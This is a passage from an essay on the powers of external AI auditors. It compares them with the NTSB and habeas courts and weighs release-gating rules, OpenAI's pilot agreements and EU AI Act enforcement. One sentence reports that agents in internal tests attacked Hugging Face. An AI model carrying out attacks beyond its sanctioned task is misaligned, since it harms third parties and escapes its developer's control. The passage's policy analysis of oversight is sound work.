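The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, can't order an airline or a regulator to do anything, but its published recommendations have a lot of influence. The law helps by letting the Board subpoena evidence and by requiring the Department of Transportation to answer its recommendations within 90 days. A regulator can then turn a recommendation into a binding rule. An AI audit law could copy the duty to answer fairly easily, but METR currently publishes its reports without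 any of these supports.

Publication is also less effective when the developer can remove the evidence. A habeas judge who has read a secret file can issue a binding order even if the public never sees the file, but an auditor who can only persuade becomes less persuasive with each redaction. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled would be more useful to a legislator if an outside expert could check the main evidence.

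Another reply is to tie a model's release to an audit. A mild version would bar the developer from launching until the auditor had finished and published its report. That would solve the problem of three-day testing windows and give others time to react, but the developer could still launch after a damning report. A stronger version would require the auditor's approval. This is the nearest match to a court's power, but it would let a few people at a non-profit hold up a product worth billions of dollars, with no duty to give reasons and no court to hear an appeal. The developer would also have much more reason to choose a lenient auditor.

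Both versions would miss some of the most serious cases. Agents in internal tests attacked Hugging Face, and one of the models involved was available only inside OpenAI. As Apollo Research argues, some of the worst risks may arise during internal use, long before a release. To cover these risks, a rule would have to apply when a company starts using a model internally, or perhaps when it starts a large training run. Both are harder for an outsider to see than a launch.

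Of the OpenAI pilots, Transluce's agreement comes closest to providing corrective power. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take disputes over access there. OpenAI said in 2024 that this committee, with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Transluce's evidence will therefore reach people who can act on it, but they belong to the organisation under review, and Transluce can't appeal if they do nothing. A detainee at Guantánamo could likewise send new evidence to the Deputy Secretary of Defense.

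An outside regulator with the same evidence would be a better match. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a developer that doesn't comply. Because the Commission can act without an auditor's permission, the auditor doesn't need the power to stop a model if the Commission will read its report. None of the three arrangements of 2026 connects the auditor to a regulator in this way. An auditor that found something alarming could tell the developer and, after redaction, the public, but no official would have a duty to respond.
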